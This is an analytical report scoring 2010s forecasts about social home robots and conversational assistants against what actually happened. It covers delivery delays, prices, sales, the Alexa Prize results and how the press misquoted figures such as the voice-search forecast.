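The MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal opened Jibo's crowdfunding campaign on 16 July 2014 with a target of $100,000. *Cheery social robot owes it all to its inner Linux* (Brown, 2014) gave the price as $499 and reported that backers would get their robots in December 2015, with a commercial launch in 2016. The campaign page, *JIBO, The World's First Social Robot for the Home* (Breazeal, 2014), listed 4,800 robots on order, and the total raised eventually reached $3.66 million.

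CBS News' *Coming in 2015* listed five roles for the finished Jibo robot: an assistant that gave reminders, a storyteller, a photographer, a messenger that could also stand in for an absent person, and a companion. MetaFilter's *JIBO can’t wait to meet you* (2014) describes bolder scenes from the campaign video, in which Jibo stands in for an absent relative at Thanksgiving dinner and reads to a child at bedtime. The campaign page said that some of what the video showed might not be ready at launch, but that all of it would be possible later.

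Jibo, which went on general sale in autumn 2017, could recognise up to 16 people, report the weather and sports scores, tell jokes, take photographs and dance, according to the company's launch announcement (Jibo, 2017). International Business Times noted that it could not make calls or play music. It is unclear whether it told stories. The company's website advertised them, but one owner complained a year later that Jibo had never told the grandchildren one. Jibo could therefore take photographs and provide limited assistance, but could not yet do much as a messenger. Rich Sadowsky, the company's former head of security, said "We didn't quite get to useful with Jibo" when he spoke to Xconomy for *Jibo’s Last Dance, and the Social Robot’s Hope for the Afterlife*.

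The company also delayed the software kit that outside developers needed to write new functions. It had promised the kit before the robots shipped, but at launch it said the kit would come in 2018. The delay was serious because Breazeal had said that the "personal robots revolution" would come from making the robot a platform for many uses, as The Robot Report recalled in June 2018. In comments under that article, buyers of the developer edition said they had never received the software.

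The retail price was $899, which gives a log ratio of ln(899 ÷ 499) = +0.59. This slightly overstates the forecast error, because $499 was a price for early backers and CBS News had warned that the final price would probably be higher.

The first backers received their robots in September 2017, 38 months after the campaign began. The company had promised them in 17 months, so the slippage factor is:

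38 ÷ 17 = 2.2

The company did not get much better at predicting the date as the work went on. After a first delay to spring 2016, it announced in April that Jibo would ship in October, according to SlashGear's *Jibo The Companion Robot Will Start Shipping In October*. It took 17 months instead of six, or 2.8 times as long as predicted. The error had fallen from 21 months to 11, but customers who had already waited almost two years would reasonably have expected a more reliable date.

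In mid-2016 the company cancelled its orders from 45 countries because it judged that Jibo would not work well enough there. Jibo still did better than some crowdfunded products. The Robot Report cites a 2015 University of Pennsylvania study that put the failure rate of projects on Kickstarter, another crowdfunding site, at around one in ten. The study's standard would count a Jibo that reached a backer in Boston 21 months late as a success.

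Jibo never published its total sales. More than 2,500 backers had their robots by October 2017, according to VentureBeat, and *Social robot maker Jibo sells off assets* (Crowe, 2018) cites a source who said that "thousands" were still working in November 2018. The company had raised nearly $73 million in venture capital. To take in that much at $899 each, before manufacturing costs, it would have had to sell about 81,000 robots, 17 times the number ordered in its campaign. It laid off some staff within weeks of the launch and most of the rest by June 2018, then sold its patents and other assets.

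In March 2019 some Jibos played their owners a farewell message saying that the servers the robots relied on would soon be turned off. Xconomy reports that hundreds of robots may have received the message before former employees withdrew it because the decision to turn off the servers was not yet final. But within days one owner reported that speech recognition had stopped working. The first backers had waited 38 months for their robots, and at least some of those robots began to fail 18 months after they arrived. A subsidiary of the Japanese telecoms group NTT later took over the technology.

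### Kuri

Kuri was a half-metre robot on wheels from Mayfield Robotics, a startup owned by the German engineering group Bosch. In January 2017 the company announced that the first ones would ship for that year's holiday season (Mayfield Robotics, 2017). The price was $699, with a $100 deposit.

Mayfield promised less conversation than Jibo's makers had. In *Mayfield Robotics Announces Kuri, a $700 Home Robot*, Ackerman liked that Kuri answered with beeps and head and eye movements, because people expect a talking machine to respond as a person would. Kuri was supposed to send video of the house to its owner's phone, play music, read bedtime stories, and play podcasts while following people around the house.

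It is hard to say how well Kuri did these things, so this report does not grade them. Quartz reported that Mayfield lent no robots to reviewers and that its 2018 demonstrations were heavily scripted. Kuri had impressed the same Quartz reporter at its launch.

Judged by the date of first delivery, Mayfield was the more punctual company. It shipped its first robots in the winter of 2017–18, which gives a slippage factor of 1.0 if that was December and about 1.2 if it was February. These went to only a few customers. In June 2018 Mayfield was preparing a second wave of shipments, but on 24 July it stopped production and said that it would not ship the robots it had already built. Most orders have no slippage factor because they were never delivered. The date when half of the orders arrive would be a better test, because a company can meet a date for "first shipments" by delivering a handful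 of robots.

The price never rose, and Mayfield offered everyone a refund, including people who had received a robot. Mayfield did not say how many people had received one.

Mayfield knew much more about its prospects than its customers did. In August 2018 it said it had been looking for outside partners since late 2017 and had talked to "many dozens of companies" (Crowe, 2018, *Kuri robot canceled and operations halted at Mayfield Robotics*). It was still inviting people to reserve a Kuri on 15 July, nine days before it stopped. A company can hardly announce that it may run out of money, since that would scare off buyers and partners. For the same reason, a startup's delivery date is best read as conditional on finding the money.

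### Anki

Anki, a San Francisco company, delivered far more robots to buyers than Jibo or Mayfield did. Its best-known product was Cozmo, a small toy robot with an animated face. Crowe (2018) reports in *Jumpstarting the social robotics market* that Anki had sold more than 1.5 million robots by August 2018. That total is for the whole company, which also sold robotic racing cars, so it is only an upper limit on Cozmo's sales to that date. Crowe (2019) reports in *Anki shutdown* that the company took in nearly $100 million in 2017 and expected to exceed that in 2018.

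Anki announced Vector in August 2018 and began shipping it in October, on time and at the advertised price of $250. Vector looked much like Cozmo but had a more ambitious purpose. Anki advertised it as "the robot to live with" and "a living character in your home". It could recognise faces, report the weather, dance and bump fists. These functions worked, but nobody can test whether a product is a living character. Crowe wrote a few weeks after the launch that the novelty would wear off quickly, and thought Anki had been wiser to sell Cozmo as just a toy.

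Anki closed in the spring of 2019 and laid off nearly 200 people after a new round of investment fell through at the last minute. It had raised over $180 million by some estimates and over $200 million by others.

Anki's failure is the hardest to explain by high prices. Its Vector robot cost $250, 28% of Jibo's $899 price, and Anki had sold more than 300 times as many robots as Jibo had on order in its campaign. If price had been the main obstacle, Anki should have had a good business. *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum by a social robotics researcher and former doctoral student of Breazeal's, raised the possibility that something was more fundamentally wrong with the idea of a home social robot. The article ended more hopefully, comparing the three robots to Apple's Newton, a failed handheld computer of the 1990s that designers of later products learned from.

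High prices can't fully explain Anki's failure, because the company sold hundreds of thousands of robots. Anki may have charged too little to cover parts, staff and servers, while Jibo charged too much to find buyers. We can't check whether Anki's prices covered its costs because it did not publish its profits or losses. Vector also had only one Christmas season, too short a time to show what people would have paid for it in the long run.

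Before Anki, the company behind the toy dinosaur Pleo had also sold many robots and failed. Bob Christopher, a co-founder, commented under The Robot Report's article on Jibo that he had sold more than 300,000 Pleos before a market crash forced him to sell the company.

### Pepper

SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, had far more money than any of these startups. In June 2014 it unveiled Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 1.2 metres tall, and said that sales in Japan would begin the following February. Developers could buy a first batch that month, but the public had to wait until June 2015. That was 12 months after the announcement instead of the promised 8, a slippage factor of about 1.5.

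SoftBank sold the robot at the announced price of 198,000 yen, then a little under $2,000, but buyers also had to pay monthly fees that came to several times that amount over three years.

Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, report that SoftBank marketed Pepper as a home companion and shop assistant that could do work normally done by clerks, receptionists and translators. Pepper could make eye contact, gesture like a person and manage a little small talk, which was enough to greet people but far from enough to translate for them. Its main selling point, the "emotion engine", switched between states too quickly and unnaturally. According to SoftBank executives, people who met Pepper when it first appeared often asked whether it could vacuum.

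SoftBank stopped making Pepper in August 2020 because unsold robots were piling up. Reuters reported that it had made 27,000. When public sales began, SoftBank planned to make 1,000 a month, which would have totaled about 62,000 by August 2020. The log ratio of actual to planned production is therefore ln(27 ÷ 62) = −0.83. SoftBank never promised to maintain that rate for five years, but it is unlikely to have planned for less than half of it.

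The true total may be even lower. The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) gives the manufacturer's figure of 17,000 Peppers sold. Some of the gap could be robots that SoftBank made but rented out instead of selling. But Robophilosophy's *The Aldebaran Story Comes to an End* gives 17,000 as the number *produced*, so the sources conflict.

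Renewals are a better measure than sales of whether customers found Pepper useful, because customers decide whether to renew after they have paid for the robot and seen what it can do. In his article on the sale of Jibo's assets, Crowe mentions a Japanese report that only 15% of Pepper's customers were renewing their contracts.

SoftBank called the halt in Pepper production temporary. A spokeswoman said the company was "ready to restart anytime", according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank silences chatty robot Pepper for the time being* (2021). Two of Reuters' sources said restarting would be costly, according to Taipei Times' *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs*. Aldebaran, the French company that had designed Pepper, sold the last of the robots in 2024.

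By then Aldebaran belonged to United Robotics, a German group that had hoped to revive Pepper. Popa (2026), in *Boston Dynamics spinoff looks to build robots for entertainment*, calls Aldebaran Europe's own champion in social robotics. Aldebaran filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and in July Maxvision, a security-technology company from Shenzhen, bought its main assets. Maxvision set up a French subsidiary, Maxtronics, to carry on with Nao, Aldebaran's smaller robot for schools and laboratories. Maxvision's account of that plan does not mention Pepper.

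### Four launches compared

| Robot | Functions | Price | Slippage factor | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | Partly delivered | $899, not $499: log ratio +0.59 | 2.2 | Thousands, when it needed tens of thousands |
| Kuri | Too little evidence | As promised | 1.0 to 1.2 for the first few, undefined for most | Unknown, probably few |
| Vector | Small functions delivered, "living character" untestable | As promised | About 1 | Unknown, but Anki had sold 1.5 million earlier robots |
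| Pepper | Greeting delivered, skilled work not | As promised, before monthly fees | 1.5 | 17,000 to 27,000 |

The companies forecast prices more accurately than anything else, which is unsurprising because they set their own. Delivery dates are also partly within their control, and the median factor is about 1.3 if we count only Kuri's first customers. But neither forecast helps much in predicting whether a product will last. Anki kept its promises on both price and delivery date, but closed six months after Vector shipped.

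The companies said least about the number of buyers, which mattered most to their survival. Their most ambitious promises were also the hardest to test. A buyer could check whether Jibo took photographs, but not whether it was a "companion", because the word set no standard for it to meet.

### The robots that lasted

Lists that people made before they knew the outcome let us judge social robots by more than these four cases. When Jibo was running out of money in June 2018, The Robot Report named three other robots whose makers hoped to start the market: Kuri; ElliQ, a talking table-top robot for older people; and Norby, a little-known Australian robot. In November Crowe named two more, Vector and Sony's robot dog Aibo. Leaving out Norby, two of the four robots lasted, Aibo and ElliQ, while the makers of Kuri and Vector closed within a year. That is a better record than the famous failures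 suggest, although four robots are far too few to give a reliable survival rate.

Sony sold more than 11,000 of its new Aibos in Japan by mid-2018 and 20,000 by that autumn. It then brought Aibo to the United States at $2,900, including three years of online services. In June 2018, Intuition Robotics planned to start marketing its robot, ElliQ, to homes for the elderly later that year, but the general launch came in March 2022. If "later that year" meant December, the launch took 45 months instead of 6, a slippage factor of 7.5, which is more than three times Jibo's. New York State's office for the aging then agreed to give ElliQ to more than 800 older residents, so the company did not have to persuade each of them to buy one.

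Two other Japanese robots have also survived. Paro, a robotic baby seal, has been on sale since 2005, mostly to nursing homes and hospitals, and costs about $6,000. It has sold thousands of units. Lovot, a warm, wheeled robot that makes noises but does not talk, came out in 2019 at about $3,000 plus a monthly fee, and has sold more than 10,000 units. Its inventor, Kaname Hayashi, had earlier worked on Pepper. None of these makers regularly publishes sales figures, so the size of their businesses in 2026 is uncertain.

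The surviving robots are further evidence against the price explanation. Aibo, Lovot and Paro each cost at least three times as much as Jibo, while the company that made Vector, the cheapest robot discussed here, closed. The makers of Aibo, Lovot and Paro, three of the four survivors, also promised less. These robots behave like animals, so owners are unlikely to expect them to book a taxi or hold a conversation, and the robots deliver what was advertised if owners enjoy their company.

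The four survivors show that some people and institutions will pay a lot for a robot companion, and keep paying. That counts against anyone who concluded in 2019 that the idea was dead. But they don't bear out the forecasts that ordinary homes would have a social robot. Their known sales probably total a few tens of thousands of robots, a small fraction of what Anki sold before it closed.

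## What technology companies promised for chatbots and voice assistants

In the 2010s, conversational software fell short of forecasts about as badly as home robots did. By the end of 2019, the robots Jibo and Kuri were gone, and so was M, Facebook's assistant. Brands had given up on their Messenger bots, and no university had won Amazon's $1 million grant for a program that could chat for 20 minutes. The results for software and robots diverged only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

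Gartner did not define the terms in its forecasts about assistants, but the companies that built the software made some promises that users could check. Most of those promises failed because of how the software worked.

### How an assistant of the 2010s worked

Suppose someone in 2017 told a smart speaker, "Book a table for four on Friday." A typical assistant handled this in five steps.

1. Speech recognition turned the sound into text, usually as several candidate transcriptions with a confidence score for each.
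2. A classifier compared the text with a list of intents that designers had written in advance, and picked the likeliest, "book a restaurant".
3. Another program searched the text for the details that this intent needed, called slots. It put "four" in the slot for party size and "Friday" in the slot for the day, but found nothing for the time.
4. A dialogue manager, often a set of hand-written rules, chose the next move. With the time missing, the rule was to ask for it. Once every slot was full, the manager sent the details to a booking service.
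5. The software inserted the details into a sentence that a designer had written, and a synthetic voice read it out.

This worked for requests that designers had planned for. If the user then asked, "Is it noisy in there?" and no designer had written an intent for noise, the classifier could only pick a wrong intent or trigger an apology. "What about Saturday?" makes sense only with the earlier request, which the software had often already discarded. A slot that holds one number can't store "Four, or five if my sister comes."

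Designers filled such gaps by hand, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each turn. Ten kinds of reply at each of six turns make a million conversations. Designers could handle many of these the same way, but they could not write a good answer for every case.

Mistakes also accumulate. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, describe the first year of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university chatbots. Analysts judged about 11.2% of the three finalists' responses to be incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. If each response had the same independent chance of being bad, the chance of getting through n turns without a bad one would be:

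(1 − 0.112)ⁿ

A typical conversation with a finalist lasted 11 turns, which gives a 27% chance of no mistakes. At the same pace of about ten seconds a turn, a 20-minute conversation would take about 117 turns, and the chance would be less than one in a million. People forgive some mistakes, so they might still enjoy a conversation that contained a few. But to have a two-thirds chance of 20 minutes without a mistake, a program could make only about one mistake in every 290 responses. A program that seemed good enough for single requests therefore made far too many mistakes for a long conversation.

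### Siri in 2011

Apple (2011) announced Siri on 4 October 2011, ten days before the iPhone 4S went on sale, and promised that it "understands context allowing you to speak naturally". On its website, Apple also told users, "Talk to Siri as you would to a person" and "You're actually having a conversation with your iPhone", according to iClarified's *A Look at Siri Assistant for iPhone [Video]* (2011).

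Apple gave modest examples of Siri using context: interpreting "here" as the phone's location, finding "Mom" in the address book, and giving a weather forecast to someone who asked about an umbrella. These tasks involve choosing an intent or filling a slot, and Siri could do them. It could also send messages, set reminders and place calls, as Apple had said. Apple labelled Siri a beta version, which warned users that it was unfinished.

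Apple's promise of conversation was false for Siri as sold, since it mostly handled one request at a time. ChatGPT, released 11 years after Apple's announcement, was the first widely available program that people could talk to roughly as they would to a person, though only in text. OpenAI gave it a voice in September 2023, almost 12 years after the announcement.

### Microsoft's next platform

On 30 March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented an idea he called "Conversation as a Platform" to developers. He thought it could have "as profound an impact" as the graphical interface, the web or touch screens (transcript, Nadella and Myerson, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, 2016). He said human language would be the new interface, bots would be "like new applications", and digital assistants would be like new browsers. A colleague said Microsoft wanted talking to its assistant,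 Cortana, to be as easy as talking to a human.

Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, was still little used. Microsoft reported that it answered a million spoken questions a day and that more than 270 million people were using Windows 10, which works out to at most one question a day for every 270 users. Nadella also addressed Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had launched the week before and withdrawn within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. He said it was "not up to this mark".

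In a prepared stage demonstration of a future version of Skype, Microsoft's Cortana took the location of a conference from an earlier chat, blocked out the dates in a calendar, and passed the location and dates to a hotel chain's bot so that the user did not have to repeat them. This is close to what language agents now do, although Microsoft dropped Cortana from Windows in 2023.

Nadella gave no date. He said Microsoft was in the "very early days" and spoke of "the years to come", so the forecast fails this report's rule and nobody could have called it wrong in 2019. It started to come true in about 2023, when companies began putting language models into their software and connecting them to other programs. It is debatable whether the effect already matches that of the web.

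### Messenger bots and M

Two weeks after Nadella's speech, Facebook opened Messenger to businesses' bots. Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would "never have to call 1-800-FLOWERS again", according to Harvard's *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform*. Facebook told developers that 900 million people used Messenger every month.

Less than a year later, the technology news site The Information reported that bots on Messenger could meet only about 30% of requests without human help. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* presents this as the bots' combined result, while Dice's *Bots* says the figure came from testing. Nobody seems to have published the number of requests or how Facebook chose them, so 70% is not a reliable failure rate for all Messenger bots.

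The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Facebook's first partners, stopped using Messenger and went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot*. Facebook scaled back its emphasis on AI in Messenger bots, as The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reported, and looked for ways to put buttons into chats. Buttons avoid the hardest step, working out what the user wants, because they offer only requests that the software can handle.

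From August 2015, users of M, Facebook's own assistant, could ask by text message for almost anything, such as a restaurant booking or a changed flight. Facebook employed people to help answer requests and planned to use their work to automate more of the service. In October 2015 M still could not order an Uber, and Fortune (2015) pointed out that human helpers could not serve Messenger's 700 million users.

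M never got far beyond the trial. It reached about 2,000 people in California, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook pulls the plug on its M digital Messenger assistant* (2018). The figure is 10,000 in Best Practice AI's *Facebook shuts down its virtual assistant chabot experiment*, which also cites an estimate that M never automated more than 30% of its work. That matches the figure for the Messenger bots, and both may come from the same tests.

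In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would close M on the 19th. The company said it had launched M to learn what people "needed and expected of an assistant", according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018). It would not tell The Register how many people had worked behind the scenes. Facebook kept only the automatic suggestions, which offered stickers or a taxi during a chat.

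### Duplex in 2018

In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex program telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant, pausing and saying "um" like a person. The recordings caused a sensation, but Google was careful in its written claims. It said Duplex could book appointments and check opening hours, and completed most of its tasks without human help, but could not hold a general conversation.

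A year later Google gave The New York Times some figures. About 25% of calls started with a person in a call centre, and a person stepped in at some point in about 15% of the calls that the software started. The share that software handled alone was therefore:

0.75 × 0.85 = 64%

That is a majority, so Google had kept its promise by its own figures. The newspaper's tests looked worse, because people completed three of its four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* describes a restaurant worker asking one of the human callers whether he was a robot. The caller laughed and said no. But four bookings are a small sample. If software handled 64% of bookings alone, it would still complete at most one of a random four about 14% of the time.

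Google also said that it had people handle some calls for reasons unrelated to conversation, such as a name that looked like a prank or a restaurant inside a hotel, according to Android Authority (2019). Duplex did better than M mainly because it had a much narrower task. A table booking needs a day, a time, a name and a number of guests, which restaurant staff expect to hear and Duplex was built to provide.

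### The 20-minute conversation

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016. To win the $1 million grant, a university's bot had to average at least 4.0 out of 5 in the judges' ratings and hold conversations that they found coherent and engaging for 20 minutes at least two-thirds of the time, according to Amazon Science. The target had no deadline, and Ram and colleagues expected that meeting it would take "multiple years".

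| Year | Winner | Average score in the final | Average length in the final | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s | No |
| 2018 | University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s | No |
| 2020 | Emory University | 3.81 | Under 6 min 21 s for the finalists together | No |
| 2021 | Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s | No |
| 2023 | University of California, Santa Barbara | Not announced | Not announced | No |

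The 2017 and 2018 results come from Amazon Science and Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California, Davis*, and the 2020 score comes from Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI* gives the 2021 results. It also reports that the finalists' average conversation length more than doubled from 2020 to 2021, which is the basis for the limit in the third row.

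The scores did not improve steadily. Emory came closest to 4.0, but conversations were short that year. The longest conversations were in 2021, when all three finalists managed 20 minutes at least once. In the previous three contests, this had happened only once.

In 2017 the winner's conversations in the final averaged over ten minutes, but half of ordinary users' conversations with the competing bots ended within 1 minute 35 seconds.

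Emory's bot, Emora, still worked much like a flowchart. It chose a path at each reply, and it was more likely to miss a nuance and go "off the rails" as a conversation grew longer, according to Clark (2021) in *Emory team makes finals in Amazon’s Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence*. The 2021 winner, Alquist, combined prepared scenarios with a neural network that wrote replies when users said something unexpected. In Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*, its team leader, Jakub Konrád, recalled his surprise at finding Alquist and a user chatting about their partners, which nobody had programmed.

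In 2023 some bots competed for the first time using instructions to large language models instead of hand-written content. Ratings fell, with the best weekly average from Alexa users at 3.50, compared with 3.71 in 2020, as reported in *Further advances in open domain dialog systems*. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, suggest that public chatbots had raised users' expectations. The students also used smaller models than the leading commercial ones, and users disliked waiting for answers.

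People compare a bot with whatever else they have used, so a target of 4.0 is not a fixed standard. Today's best models can probably keep a willing person talking for 20 minutes, but no one has tested them under Amazon's rules. We count the target as unmet in all five contests and give no date for any later success.

### How late the promises were

| Promise | Result by its own wording | Later success by another method | Delay |
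|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2011: talk to Siri as to a person | Requests worked, conversation did not | ChatGPT, in text in 2022 and by voice in 2023 | 11 to 12 years |
| Facebook, 2015: M carries out almost any request, with growing automation | Not achieved, closed in 2018 | Language agents that book and order online, from early 2025 | 9 to 10 years after launch |
| Microsoft, 2016: conversation is the next platform | No date, little sign of it by 2019 | Language models connected to other software, from 2023 | About 7 years after the speech |
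| Facebook, 2016: no more calls to the florist | Missed | Customer service by language model, from about 2024 | About 8 years |
| Amazon, 2016: 20 minutes of good conversation | Unmet in five contests | Probable but untested | Unknown |
| Google, 2018: Duplex makes most bookings alone | Met by Google's 2019 figures | Not needed | None |

The date for customer service is the least certain. It rests on a February 2024 announcement by the payments company Klarna that its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month. Klarna later went back to hiring people for some of this work.

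### Does a late success count?

One argument for giving the companies credit is that they promised a result without promising a particular method. Apple told customers that they could talk to their phones, and Nadella told developers that people would use software by talking to it. Neither said that a classifier and a list of slots would make this possible, and users don't much care which method does. Nadella was also right about something that others doubted, and his forecast was a better guide to the following decade than those of the people in Pew's canvassing who expected little from software.

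However, if lateness doesn't matter, almost any optimistic forecast about a possible technology will eventually count as correct. Someone who had predicted every January since ELIZA appeared in 1966 that computers would soon hold a conversation would have been wrong more than fifty times, but could now call every forecast a success. The makers of home robots could also say that their forecasts just need more time. For people who acted on the promises, the date mattered most. A company that built a Messenger bot in 2016 got little use out of it, even if the forecasts for chatbots had come true by 2024.

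In 2016 the companies were confident because they expected their existing systems to improve until people could talk to them freely. Those systems did improve, but a different kind of software replaced them before they reached that point. The forecast came true, but not for the reason the companies gave, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust their next one.

Most of these promises failed as originally worded. It seems fair to give forecasters some credit for getting the direction right if they kept to the idea and changed the method. Nadella has the best claim to that credit, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Facebook deserves less for its florist promise, because it responded to failure by adding buttons.

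### Who pointed to learning from text?

A few people in the 2010s described something like the method that later worked, training a neural network on large amounts of text. In 2015 two Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, trained a network on film subtitles and on chats with a computer help desk. It could hold simple conversations without hand-written rules. They presented this as a result rather than a forecast, and noted that the program had no consistent personality.

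Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, was more specific. In May 2015 he told the Guardian that computers would have something like common sense within a decade. He based this on networks that learn to represent words and sentences as lists of numbers. The newspaper also reported that he thought programs capable of natural conversation were close. The decade ended in May 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. This is the best forecast of its kind that we found, although "common sense" has no agreed test and he gave no probability.

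Amazon's researchers had more data on conversations with bots than almost anyone. Ram and colleagues found in 2018 that careful design of the user's experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that competing teams who neglected it to concentrate on the science did not get the top ratings. They thought neural networks that write their own replies could bring "great gains", but only after the rest of the system had stopped improving, which was sound advice for teams trying to win the next contest.

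In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from millions of web pages, and listed better dialogue programs among its likely uses. OpenAI didn't say when these programs would arrive or how to measure the improvement. Amazon supplied Alexa Prize teams with a version of GPT-2 from that year on. Although the model was an early form of the method that later prevailed, some teams used it only when their other components had no good reply.

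Even success with such models did not make the timing easy to predict. After winning in August 2021 with a bot that relied partly on such a model, Konrád said that in 15 years people would not be able to tell a chatbot from a human, according to the headline of CIIRC CTU's *Amazon wants to build on our chatbot*. Less than four years later, Jones and Bergen's judges were already failing to tell them apart in short text chats.

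## How the press reported and repeated the forecasts

Most people in the 2010s came across the forecasts in news stories, marketing blogs and sales material, whose writers often changed the wording. Few read Gartner's brochures or Pew's full report. Some journalists also made their own predictions, mainly about home robots.

### From "without a human" to "by chatbot"

In 2011 Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationships with a company "without interacting with a human". The blogger Craig Bailey found the figure in a post by HubSpot, a marketing-software company, and traced it to a brochure advertising a Gartner event. It is unclear what research the number was based on.

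By about 2017, a company that sold chatbot software was telling its readers that, according to Gartner, chatbots would power 85% of all customer-service interactions by 2020. Gartner's forecast was about customers dealing with companies without a human, and it did not mention chatbots or customer service. It also covered actions such as booking a flight on a website or checking a bank balance in an app, so the company was applying the 85% to a much smaller set of interactions.

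Gartner's other forecasts show how much the two claims differed. Gartner (2015) predicted that a third of customer-service interactions would still need a human in 2017, which implies that two-thirds would not. Yet in 2018 Gartner expected only 25% of customer-service operations to use chatbots or virtual assistants by 2020. Even if those operations had sent every contact to a chatbot, chatbots would have handled only about 25% of all contacts, unless the operations were unusually large.

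Some writers repeated the forecast accurately but in a different context. In February 2018 the magazine Businessworld quoted the 2011 sentence correctly, as Digital Leadership Associates show, but in an article about bots, and called the prophecy "almost true". A reader would naturally assume that bots would soon handle the 85% in the forecast.

Gartner's prediction that people would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse changed less. TechCentral.ie's headline turned "the average person" into "you" and "bots" into "machines". The chatbot company repeated the prediction almost word for word, but in the same sentence as the altered version of the 85% prediction. A reader who checked the spouse prediction would have had more reason to trust the altered one.

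### Half of all searches by voice

Many marketers in the late 2010s believed that by 2020 half of all searches would be made by voice. The claim goes back to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In September 2014 he said that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", according to VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014). About a tenth of Baidu's queries were spoken at the time. Baidu's chief executive made nearly the same forecast about "voice and pictures", according to a Bloomberg story reposted on MQL5.

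Fast Company also interviewed Ng that month. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* quotes the magazine's article, which made the forecast conditional on progress continuing "at its current rate". The condition mattered because the share had to grow by 38% a year to get from about 10% to 50% in five years.

In 2016 Mary Meeker, an analyst at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins, included the forecast in her annual report on internet trends. A summary reposted by Marketerium (2016) names Ng and keeps the phrase "images or speech", but it omits the condition and gives the date as 2020 instead of September 2019.

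Five months later, the references to images, Ng and Baidu had disappeared too. On 3 November 2016 a marketer tweeted that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" and credited comScore, a company that measures internet audiences. The agency Edit reproduced the tweet in a post that doubted the number, since it implied about 1.2 trillion voice searches a year on Google alone. Bizibl's *Just say it* repeated the figure and credited comScore without questioning it, as did an article summary on the website of YouGov, a polling company. In 2020, *3 Strategies for the Future of Voice-Enabled AI*, on the website of the business school Wharton, still repeated a prediction of "close to half".

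In January 2020 Brodie Clark, who writes about search marketing, emailed comScore. The company replied that it had never published the prediction, which was Ng's. When Clark asked what it had done to correct the error, it said that it explained this to anyone who asked. SISTRIX, which makes search-marketing software, had looked for the figure in comScore's presentation on voice and not found it.

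If Ng meant Baidu, his forecast is unresolved, because we found no count of Baidu's spoken and image queries for 2019. Clark quotes another marketer who says Chinese speakers often find talking faster than typing characters on a phone, so a high share at Baidu would be weak evidence about Google's share. The popular version of the forecast was much too high. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* estimates 13% for 2019, a log ratio of ln(13 ÷ 50) = −1.35, though the basis for the estimate is unclear. Google announced in 2016 that 20% of American searches were spoken, but SISTRIX points out that this included commands such as setting an alarm, and that Google published no newer figure in the next three and a half years.

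comScore's denial did not end the claim's career. Kommando Tech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists it among the key statistics, in the future tense. Further down, the same page explains that Ng made the forecast in 2014, that it covered images as well, and that people often misquote it.

People who repeated these forecasts made them less likely to come true by narrowing the category while keeping the percentage. They dropped "or images" from one forecast and changed "without a human" to "by chatbot" in the other. Every spoken search is a search by speech or images, but not every search by speech or images is spoken. Anyone who scores only the popular versions will therefore judge Ng and Gartner too harshly.

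### Sex robots in the Pew report

The main finding of Pew's 2014 canvassing was that experts were almost evenly split over whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. One of the nearly 1,900 respondents, Stowe Boyd of GigaOM Research, ended an answer that covered pizza delivery, farming and X-rays by predicting that "robotic sex partners will be a commonplace" by 2025.

Fortune's *Robots could soon be in your office … and your bedroom* reported the split correctly and left Boyd until the end. Dickson's *New report says we're all going to have sex with robots* attributed one man's opinion to the whole report, although the article concedes that such robots are a long way off. Dickson also wrote that 52% of the experts did not expect the technology to be advanced enough to replace many workers. Pew Research Center had written nearly the opposite, that this group expected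 machines to take over many jobs but trusted people to create new ones.

By contrast, a Harvard Business Review headline listed on Robohub's archive page *Pew Research Center* was blunt but close to the finding: "Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job".

Erik Sofge objected to the report itself in Popular Science's *Sex Bots, Robo-Maids, and Other Sci-Fi Myths of the Coming Robot Economy*. He argued that technology experts who don't build robots overlook what it takes to make and sell one, including manufacturing costs and regulation. His example was Marshall Brain, a programmer who predicted in 2004 that airline pilots would be out of work by 2015. Sofge wrote that the best-known sex robot, Roxxxy, had appeared at a trade show in 2010 but that nobody could buy it. Even dolls without motors started at $5,000, and he argued that making sex robots common within 11 years would take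 several breakthroughs just to bring down the price.

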